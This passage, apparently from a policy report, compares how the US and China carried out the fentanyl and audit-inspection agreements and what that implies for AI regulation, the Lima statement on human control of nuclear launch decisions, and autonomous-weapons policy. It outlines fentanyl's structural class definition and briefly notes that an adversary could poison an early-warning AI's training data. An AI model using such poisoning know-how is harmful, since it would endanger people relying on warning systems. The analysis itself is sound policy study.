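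Trust has since become very low, according to *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang 2025). Washington accuses China of several campaigns with code names ending in "Typhoon". In one, hackers hid in American power, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for wartime sabotage. In another, they spied on telephone companies. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that since 2022 the NSA had been attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. The 2015 promise covers none of this. It comes closer to covering the newer American complaints that Chinese companies copy AI models, but it binds only governments.

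## Two US–China agreements carried out by regulators: fentanyl and company audits

On 1 December 2018 Xi Jinping promised Donald Trump that China would place all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, and the rule took effect five months later. In August 2022 American and Chinese regulators signed a protocol giving American inspectors access to the audit files of Chinese companies, and by December the inspectors had tested it and found that it worked. In both cases civilian agencies wrote and enforced the details, mostly under laws they already had. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States almost stopped, but Mexican traffickers made the drug from Chinese chemicals instead, and American overdose deaths kept rising for several years. American inspectors were still working in China in October 2026, although officials in Washington suspect that China has found ways around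 the audit agreement.

### Banning drugs one at a time

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. Governments usually control such drugs by name. A chemist can then change a few atoms and sell the result legally until officials identify the new substance, study it and add it to the list. China controlled fentanyl this way for years. In March 2017 it banned four more varieties, including the extremely strong carfentanil, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of Carfentanil And Other Fentanyl Compounds* (2017). By early 2019 it had listed 25. Laboratories could make thousands, according to a United Nations estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

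Xi made the promise at a dinner with Trump during the G20 summit in Buenos Aires. In return for several Chinese concessions, Trump postponed a planned increase in tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods. The White House announced that Xi had agreed "to designate Fentanyl as a Controlled Substance", but China had already controlled fentanyl itself for years. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said more precisely that China would schedule "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances" and start revising its laws, as quoted in CNN's *China agrees to make fentanyl a controlled substance after talks with US*. Lawyers call this class scheduling, which means controlling a whole family of chemically related drugs at once.

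To write such a rule, officials have to say what makes a molecule a member of the family. At the centre of fentanyl is a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, called a piperidine ring. A short chain ending in a benzene ring, the phenethyl group, hangs from that nitrogen. On the far side of the central ring sits a second nitrogen atom, which carries another benzene ring and a small fragment called a propionyl group. China's definition, which UNODC's *China* (2019) sets out, covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes:

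- another fragment of the same chemical type (an acyl group) in place of the propionyl group;
- a different single aromatic ring in place of the benzene ring on the second nitrogen;
- extra atoms or groups, from a list of ten kinds, on the central ring;
- any group except a lone hydrogen atom in place of the phenethyl group.

All four drugs that China had banned by name in 2017 fit this definition. Three have a different acyl group from fentanyl, and carfentanil has an extra group on the central ring. Under the new rule, a prosecutor needs only a laboratory report on the molecule's structure and does not have to show how strong the drug is or that anyone has sold it before. Liu Yuejin, a senior Chinese drug control official, said this would stop sellers from escaping punishment by "simply modifying one or several atoms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl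 drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019).

A class rule covers only the molecules its wording describes. China's rule made an exception for hydrogen, so it left out norfentanyl, which has hydrogen in place of fentanyl's phenethyl group. Norfentanyl has little effect as a drug but can be turned into fentanyl in one step. China did not control it until September 2024.

### Five months in Beijing, seven years in Congress

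On 1 April 2019 the Ministry of Public Security and China's health and medicines regulators jointly announced the new rule (Zhang 2019, *China to add fentanyl to controlled narcotics list*). It took effect on 1 May. The agencies could move this fast because they did not need a new law and only had to add the fentanyl class to a supplementary list of non-medical drugs. Rules in force since October 2015 already prohibited making, selling or exporting any drug on that list, according to Yicai Global.

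They had also worked with American chemists and police for years. By January 2018 the two sides were regularly exchanging scientific data, trafficking trends and drug samples, according to the DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018). The ban also cost Chinese industry very little. The Congressional Research Service reports that the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties, has identified 183 fentanyl-related substances with no known legitimate use.

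The United States had acted first, in February 2018, when the DEA used emergency powers to ban fentanyl-related substances as a class. The DEA's order could last only two years, so Congress extended the ban repeatedly, once for just three weeks, while members argued about long mandatory prison sentences and about whether the ban would catch harmless substances or obstruct medical research. Trump signed a permanent ban, the HALT Fentanyl Act, in July 2025, more than seven years after the DEA's order. The delay did little harm because a class ban was in force throughout. But it shows how long Congress can take to make a rule permanent even when members of both parties support it, and an American promise that needs new legislation could easily take as long to carry out.

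In August 2019 Trump complained that Xi had promised to stop sales of fentanyl to the United States and that "this never happened". Xi had actually promised to make the drugs illegal, and enforcement of the Chinese rule had only just begun. That November a Chinese court sentenced nine traffickers after an investigation that began with an American tip. The White House called the case a positive step.

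### From parcels to precursors

In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to DEA figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. In March 2025 the State Department said that "almost no" fentanyl or similar drugs had been found coming directly from China since the 2019 rule. The United States could check this without sending anyone to China, because its customs officers open parcels and its laboratories test what they find.

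Mexico replaced China as the main source of fentanyl for the American market starting in about 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico’s Role* (2025). Mexican groups had already been making some of the drug, so part of this shift would probably have happened anyway. These groups bought the ingredients, known as precursors, largely from Chinese companies. Precursors are harder to control than the finished drug because the same chemical industry supplies makers of medicines, pesticides, plastics and electronics, so a complete ban would hurt lawful customers, according to Liu's written testimony to a House subcommittee, *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis* (2026). Other traffickers turned to nitazenes, a family of opioids with a different structure that the fentanyl definition does not cover. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025.

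China's class ban did what Xi had said it would, but annual US deaths from overdoses involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, still doubled, from about 36,000 in 2019 to a peak of 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. They had fallen to about 37,400 by 2025.

Researchers disagree about why deaths then fell. Liu discusses an article in *Science* by Vangelov and colleagues, who argue that a sudden fentanyl shortage began in the middle or at the end of 2023, possibly because of Chinese action against precursors. Liu thinks this is plausible but unproven, since treatment and naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, had also become easier to get. The timing also fits the Chinese explanation poorly, because China's next formal controls on precursors came into force in September 2024, about a year after the shortage is supposed to have begun. Quieter pressure on Chinese sellers may have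 started earlier, but it is hard to see from outside.

### The suspension of 2022 and the return of talks

China suspended drug cooperation along with the military talks on 5 August 2022, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The class ban stayed in force because it was already Chinese law, but joint investigations and work on new substances, which depended on relations with the United States, mostly stopped.

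Precursors offer a rough way to measure the cost. UN members vote to put a chemical under international control, and each country then has to write its own rule. China took much longer over the group of chemicals that was waiting when it suspended cooperation:

| Precursors | UN vote | Chinese control in force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPP and ANPP | March 2017 | February 2018 | 11 months |
| 4-AP, boc-4-AP and norfentanyl | March 2022 | September 2024 | 30 months |
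| 4-piperidone and boc-4-piperidone | March 2024 | July 2025 | 16 months |

The longest gap includes all fifteen months of the suspension, though three cases are weak evidence and officials may have had technical reasons for some of the delay.

Xi and Joe Biden agreed to resume cooperation when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and a joint working group on drugs first met in Beijing in January 2024. In return, the day after the summit, the US Commerce Department lifted a restriction on exports to a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. Commerce had imposed the restriction in 2020 over repression in Xinjiang, and Chinese officials had complained ever since that it affected their national drug laboratory.

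The results since then have been mixed. Liu describes a case in which American prosecutors charged a chemical company, Hubei Aoks, and several of its employees, and the Chinese ministry told the prosecutors that it had made arrests and dissolved the company. But the State Department said in 2025 that Chinese enforcement was "uneven and opaque" and that in many instances China had not acted against companies selling chemicals not yet on a list. The United States has also cut back its presence in China. In 2024 the DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou and kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong.

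### Tariffs, Busan and the precursor controls

In February 2025 Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, saying Beijing had failed to stop the precursor trade, and a month later he doubled it. China replied that the real problem was American demand and that the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation. It still finished controlling all the fentanyl precursors on the UN list that summer, as a 1988 convention required.

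On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and Trump agreed to halve the tariff. Eleven days later, Chinese agencies led by the Ministry of Commerce required exporters to get a licence before sending any of 13 precursors to the United States, Mexico or Canada. Yates (2026) lists this requirement among China's measures of that year. A buyer could avoid the rule by having the chemicals sent to another country first. China also promised stricter controls on exports of certain chemicals to all destinations.

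The US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariffs in February 2026, but China kept its controls. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, it extended them to three more chemicals and told companies to prevent diversion of eight others that remained legal. The timing suggests that Beijing saves new controls for summits. Such a practice produces quick results when leaders meet but gives Chinese officials a reason to hold back between summits.

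### The threat to delist Chinese companies

The audit dispute was older. When a company sells shares in the United States, an accounting firm has to check its books, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has to be able to inspect that firm. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors read the firm's working papers, which record what the firm checked and found. The PCAOB inspects firms from more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade China would not give it full access. Chinese officials said the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no right to investigate on Chinese soil. Zhang Shidong of the South China Morning Post traces talks on the subject back to at least 2012.

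In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act with almost no opposition, and Trump signed it that December. The act required the PCAOB to decide each year whether a foreign government was blocking its inspections. After three consecutive findings of obstruction, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the blocked auditors. The PCAOB made its first such finding about China in 2021 and had to decide again by the end of 2022. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk, including Alibaba, according to Inquirer Business' *Chinese firms avert delisting* (2022).

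China began to give way in April, according to the law firm Orrick (2022), when the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) proposed dropping a rule that Chinese regulators must lead any inspection. The CSRC also started to pass on documents that the PCAOB had requested for three investigations. On 26 August, three weeks after China suspended military talks and cooperation on drugs, the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance.

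The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the protocol lists three terms. The board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its inspectors would see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone who had worked on an audit. The CSRC described the arrangement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Each side could therefore tell its public that it had defended its principle. But the deal required inspections within weeks, and these soon tested the two descriptions in practice.

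### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities until after the signing. It sent more than 30 staff, over twice the usual number, to Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November. Working there kept American inspectors off the mainland, but China had to let the audit records leave. According to the South China Morning Post, it had never before allowed that for an inspection.

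The inspectors deliberately asked for the kind of file that China had refused in the past, including audits of large state-owned companies and of companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits and added three as they learned more, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. They read thousands of pages. They also asked for copies to keep, in two batches with separate deadlines, to test whether the Chinese side would deliver on time, and it met both deadlines. The CSRC produced every witness on a list the PCAOB had handed over in August, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the inspections.

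On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. Its chair, Erica Williams, said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). Williams had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports her claim, since a decade of talks had failed and China moved only when the deadline came near. Beijing could lower the stakes if state-controlled companies delisted voluntarily, and two weeks before the signing PetroChina, Sinopec and three others had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

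The inspectors got access to the files, but Williams warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health". Nicodemus later reported in Compliance Week that the inspectors had found unacceptable deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. The PCAOB has since fined Chinese firms and, in March 2024, punished three partners of KPMG China. Congress also strengthened the threat of a trading ban at the end of 2022 by cutting the period before a ban from three years to two.

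The inspections have continued every year, including during the tariff war of 2025, and now also take place on the mainland. PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, a board member's speech from September 2025, reports critical findings at every Chinese and Hong Kong firm inspected. It also points to a possible gap, since about 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year and most of them used auditors from outside China. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported that SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators in February 2026 that new board members would examine whether access was really robust, amid suspicions that China was gaming the deal. In October the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing,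 according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect.

### What the regulators had, and what an AI rule would have

China cut off drug cooperation and signed the audit protocol in the same month, so the state of relations with Washington cannot explain both decisions. China faced different penalties for refusing to cooperate in each case. It lost little by ending drug cooperation, which American officials wanted more than Chinese officials wanted to give. If it had broken off the audit talks, its companies would have lost access to American investors after a deadline set by Congress. That threat was also easy to lift, because the law stated exactly what China had to do and let inspectors decide whether it had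 done so.

Besides a penalty, three conditions helped regulators carry out the two agreements. The agencies on both sides already had legal powers, so they could act without waiting for a legislature. They could define what they were regulating, whether a molecule or a set of working papers. Each also had a counterpart that did similar work and understood the technical questions. Progress was slower where one of these conditions was missing. Fentanyl precursors, for example, are harder to define as contraband than fentanyl is, and China has controlled them a few at a time.

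The United States may be slower than China to carry out a rule on dangerous AI models, because its regulators have weaker legal powers over them. In China the likely agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, probably together with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and register their algorithms, so Beijing could change this procedure to add a test of, for example, whether a model helps with biological weapons. In the United States the natural choice is the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested both American and Chinese models, though American companies have submitted theirs voluntarily. Commerce can restrict exports, and the Treasury, whose secretary speaks for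 Washington on the AI dialogue, can impose sanctions, but neither has a general power to stop an American company from releasing a model at home.

Defining a dangerous model is harder still, because nothing in a model's structure corresponds to the piperidine ring in fentanyl. Regulators could set a threshold for the computing power used in training. That is easy to state, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Regulators could instead define a dangerous model by what it does in an agreed set of tests. That would come closer to the danger, but the two governments would have to share the tests, and a good test for help with a biological weapon contains information that neither wants to spread. A narrower rule, such as requiring companies to screen certain requests about named germs, might be easier to write, but like any list it would miss whatever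 it didn't name.

The agencies that would work together on AI are also poorly matched. The Cyberspace Administration focuses much of its effort on political content, and its assessments check whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable to the Communist Party. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in 2025 to deal with foreign safety institutes, is a network of research bodies without regulatory power. AI testers in the two countries also have no history of cooperation like that of DEA chemists, who were exchanging samples with Chinese colleagues well before Xi made the promise in Buenos Aires. Exchanging test methods, which Bessent has proposed for the new dialogue, would be a sensible way to begin.

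The obvious American penalty, cutting off advanced chips, would probably work badly because China would expect to be denied them whether or not it complied. Washington already restricts chip sales for military and commercial reasons, and it is unlikely to relax those limits just because a Chinese company has passed a safety test. Restricting market access might work better. Either government could bar companies from selling AI services in its market unless inspectors had tested their models. But American firms sell very little AI in China, so the threat would fall mainly on Chinese companies, as it did with audits, and Beijing would have no similar leverage over American ones.

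China also took on almost all the obligations in both agreements. It changed its drug laws and opened its audit files, while the United States mostly agreed to withhold or reduce penalties. For Beijing to accept an AI rule as equal, the rule would have to let Chinese testers examine American models too, and no American regulator has had to arrange this. None of these agencies could give orders to the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army, so they could enforce a rule against misuse by companies and criminals but not one on weapons.

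## From a rumoured AI weapons ban in 2023 to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 11 November 2023, four days before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. The meeting produced only an agreement to hold government talks on AI, which took place once, in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders made a much narrower promise in Lima that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their countries' first joint position on the subject, although neither government had shown any sign of wanting to hand that decision to a machine. A year later, the United States voted against a UN resolution that went further, and China abstained.

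### The ban that did not happen

The newspaper's story, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, relied on two unnamed sources and described the expected pledge as a "landmark agreement" that would cover drones as well as warheads. But the only sentence on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) mentions no weapons. It reports that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, called the result a "modest deliverable" and wrote that the Chinese version was even vaguer, listing AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation.

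Several specialists had doubted before the leaders met that they would agree to a ban. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* gives their reasons. Neither government had shown willingness to accept a binding limit on its military use of AI, and American law arguably stopped a president from accepting one without Congress. The United States was promoting voluntary principles for military AI that year, partly to head off calls for a binding ban, and China had refused to endorse them. The two governments also defined autonomous weapons very differently. An American ambassador, Matt Murray, had told reporters not to expect an "agreement" on AI.

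The nuclear half of the rumour was more believable. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Yet the United States had just had trouble getting other governments to agree to a similar commitment. The first version of its voluntary principles, published in February 2023, repeated a commitment the United States had made with Britain and France to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. By November American diplomats had removed the passage because other governments wanted much more discussion of the subject and might have refused to sign.

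The newspaper's sources may have mistaken a proposal for a deal. The White House was interested in discussing nuclear command with China, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

### Unofficial talks since 2019

By then, experts from the two countries had been discussing military AI for four years in a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between people outside government. Many participants in such talks are former officials, but governments can ignore or disown their conclusions. At a conference in Beijing in July 2019, staff of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested the dialogue to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. The first round took place that October. The two institutions had held 11 rounds by January 2025, some online during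 the pandemic and the rest in third countries, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event where participants described their work.

Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under Biden, led the American team in the later rounds. The team also included Chris Meserole, an AI policy specialist who helped start the dialogue, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Chinese participants included Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai. More than 20 other Chinese experts contributed at various times.

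The two teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole explained that if each country believed the other was unaware of the dangers, each would have a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. Schneider wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and deliberately did not say which country it belonged to. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Even the first scenarios involved nuclear weapons, and the participants were willing to discuss them.

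They also found that they were using the same terms in different senses, so in 2023 a working group was compiling a glossary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed the first six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to write common ones, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains. The glossary came out that August. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the working group, said that even a phrase such as "meaningful human control" could show how differently the two sides thought about risk.

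By the spring of 2024 the teams had reached a common understanding that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl later said with some pride that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle" in Lima. The United States had already made a broader commitment with Britain and France, so it did not need the dialogue to suggest the idea. The talks may have mattered more on the Chinese side. They showed American officials that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle, and they let those experts present it in Beijing as something they had helped to work out. But no public record shows how the Chinese leadership reached its decision, and Brookings has an interest in claiming some credit.

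### One day in Geneva

The two governments took six months to arrange the talks that Biden and Xi had promised. Shortly before the meeting, American officials told reporters they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and did not expect a joint statement. They ruled out joint research. They also said American "technology protection policies", which include controls on chip exports, were not up for negotiation, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024).

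The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans, who included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America and Oceania department, led a delegation from six bodies, among them the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024), but American officials would not say whether they would prioritise the subject in Geneva.

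Washington had thus sent technology specialists, while Beijing had put a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States in charge. Each government published its own account, and these fit that difference:

- Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, called the discussion "candid and constructive". Watson wrote that the Americans had stressed safe and trustworthy systems and had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", without giving an example.
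- The Chinese Foreign Ministry also called the exchange constructive, in a text that Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* translates. It said that China wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and that its delegation had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure".

China objected mainly to the limits on its access to advanced chips, and its delegation wanted to discuss them, but this was the one subject the Americans had refused to negotiate. Biden had also signed an order in August 2023 restricting American investment in Chinese AI (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, 2024). To Chinese officials, American safety proposals looked like part of the same effort to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that they "naturally" saw any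 American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

The Biden administration never held a second meeting. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who had worked on China in the Obama White House, called the Geneva talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides arrived with different expectations because diplomats had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. Better preparation would probably have helped, but it could not have resolved the dispute over chips. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued a week after the meeting that export controls would probably remain a sore point in any later talks.

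The US and Chinese delegations that met in Geneva in 2024 had one day to discuss all of AI, whereas the scientists who met there in 1958 had seven weeks for a single question, whether outsiders could detect a nuclear test.

### The Lima statement

For most of 2024 China seemed unlikely to make any promise about nuclear weapons. In July it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September about 60 of the roughly 100 countries at a conference in Seoul adopted a non-binding "blueprint" on military AI, which included a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

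Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, eleven days after Donald Trump's election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). When a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", referring to the town that hosted the 2023 summit, and added, "We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

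The wording may help to explain the change. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul pledge covered "all actions" concerning their use. China could also present the Lima statement as a bargain between equals, whereas in Seoul it would have been one of dozens of countries signing a document that Washington favoured.

The leaders signed nothing, but both governments published the central sentence in almost the same words, so officials had probably cleared it in advance. They differed on the rest of the passage about AI. The Chinese column follows the English text that Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces:

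| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes |
| Addressing the risks of AI and improving its safety | Yes | No |
| Developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Yes | No |

The last row was the only part of the American text that covered military uses of AI other than the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may have objected to the word "responsible". A year earlier, Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had told Breaking Defense that Beijing often resists the term in military matters because it sees the word as politically charged and vague.

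### What the promise leaves open

The Lima sentence covers one step in a nuclear launch, the leader's decision. Before that, planners choose targets and prepare the options the leader will pick from, satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, and analysts judge whether a signal is real. Afterwards, a communications network transmits the order to the crews who carry it out.

Some of the worst dangers arise before anyone decides whether to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Humans fully controlled the launch decision throughout, and the danger came from the warning system. An AI model analysing the same signals could make a similar mistake, and engineers would have trouble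 finding it in advance because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train the model on. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* adds that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that the model ignored certain threats, and that this might go unnoticed until a crisis.

Software that gives advice creates a different problem. RSIS warns that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a colleague's opinion, so people under pressure may rely on them too heavily. Suppose a system calculates a 97 per cent chance of an attack and predicts that the best response will be impossible in six minutes. The president can still reject its advice, but has no time to find out how the system arrived at the figure. Neither government has explained how much time or independent information "human control" requires, or offered the other a way to check.

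The Lima promise does not cover conventional weapons, even when they affect nuclear ones. Either country can still use AI to search for the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to carry out a cyberattack on its warning radars. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces might decide to use them early, and this would not break the promise if a human gave the order.

### What the promise cost

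The statement arguably had very little value, because neither side gave anything up. The United States already had such a policy, and Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that in October 2024 Biden had signed a memorandum barring AI from bypassing existing nuclear launch procedures. Sullivan said in Lima that there was no "imminent risk" of either country giving AI control of its weapons. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the launch decision to themselves, since a machine that could launch missiles without Xi or Biden would reduce their power. The same reasoning does not apply to drones. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* argues that most armed forces want the faster reactions of autonomous weapons, so they have no incentive to renounce them.

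Others thought the statement mattered because of its subject. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, presented it as a first step on nuclear arms and AI, where the two countries had made little progress. An opinion article in Arab News disagreed that the statement was "low-hanging fruit", because China is wary of American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, says the statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy".

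Both accounts can be true. The promise did not require either military to give up anything it was known to want, but China did stop refusing to discuss the matter. The year of effort spent on one sentence is some evidence that this concession was hard for Beijing, and weaker evidence that the promise reduced the risk of war.

The promise could become more valuable with time. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide, which would make automation more tempting. The history of multiple warheads suggests that governments find it easiest to give up a capability before either has built it, and the two leaders made the Lima promise at that stage. Any later government that wanted an automated launch system would have to break a public commitment,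 although it could probably do so in secret.

### After Biden

When a reporter at the Lima briefing asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." During the handover he urged the new officials to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation. The two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and CNAS reported in early May 2026 that no further talks had followed. The two governments did not return to the subject until the summits of 2026.

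In the meantime, other countries took up the issue at the United Nations, where the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites the Lima statement and urges other governments to make similar ones. But the Assembly asked for considerably more than Biden and Xi had promised. It demanded "human control and oversight" over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI, and urged nuclear-armed countries to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this.

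The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, according to RSIS, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The American vote against the resolution was therefore compatible with the Lima promise. It suggests that Washington wants to keep the option of using AI for warning, planning and communications, which the promise does not rule out.

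On the same day, the Trump administration also voted against a more general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations, China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time its delegation raised a broader objection. It warned of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralized control, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

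CNAS suggested in 2026 that the two governments send the Lima promise to working-level experts, who could settle what it requires in practice. Those experts would need to come from the organisations that run the warning systems and write the launch procedures. Neither country had listed any of those organisations in Geneva.

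## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations and the positions of Washington and Beijing

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's main forum on autonomous weapons met in Geneva and failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. They decided instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and to settle later whether it would be legally binding. Campaigners have called for a ban on these weapons for more than a decade, and most governments now support binding rules. The United States opposes a treaty and relies on Pentagon rules that do not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright. China says it would support a treaty, but it defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. Both countries are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, in which jamming would often cut the link between a drone and its operator.

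### The Pentagon's rules

The Defense Department set out American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous.

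The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American diplomats said that the appropriate level varies by weapon, by type of warfare and even by function within the same weapon. They added that a person can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon manually. A commander who understands how a drone behaves and decides to release it over a particular area for two hours has exercised judgment, even if the drone finds its own targets.

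A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces start using them. The developers have to show, among other things, that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it will either finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or stop. Lawyers must also review it. The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need".

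The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, praises this policy for its openness compared with the secrecy of other countries. But the directive is an internal order, so a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other government.

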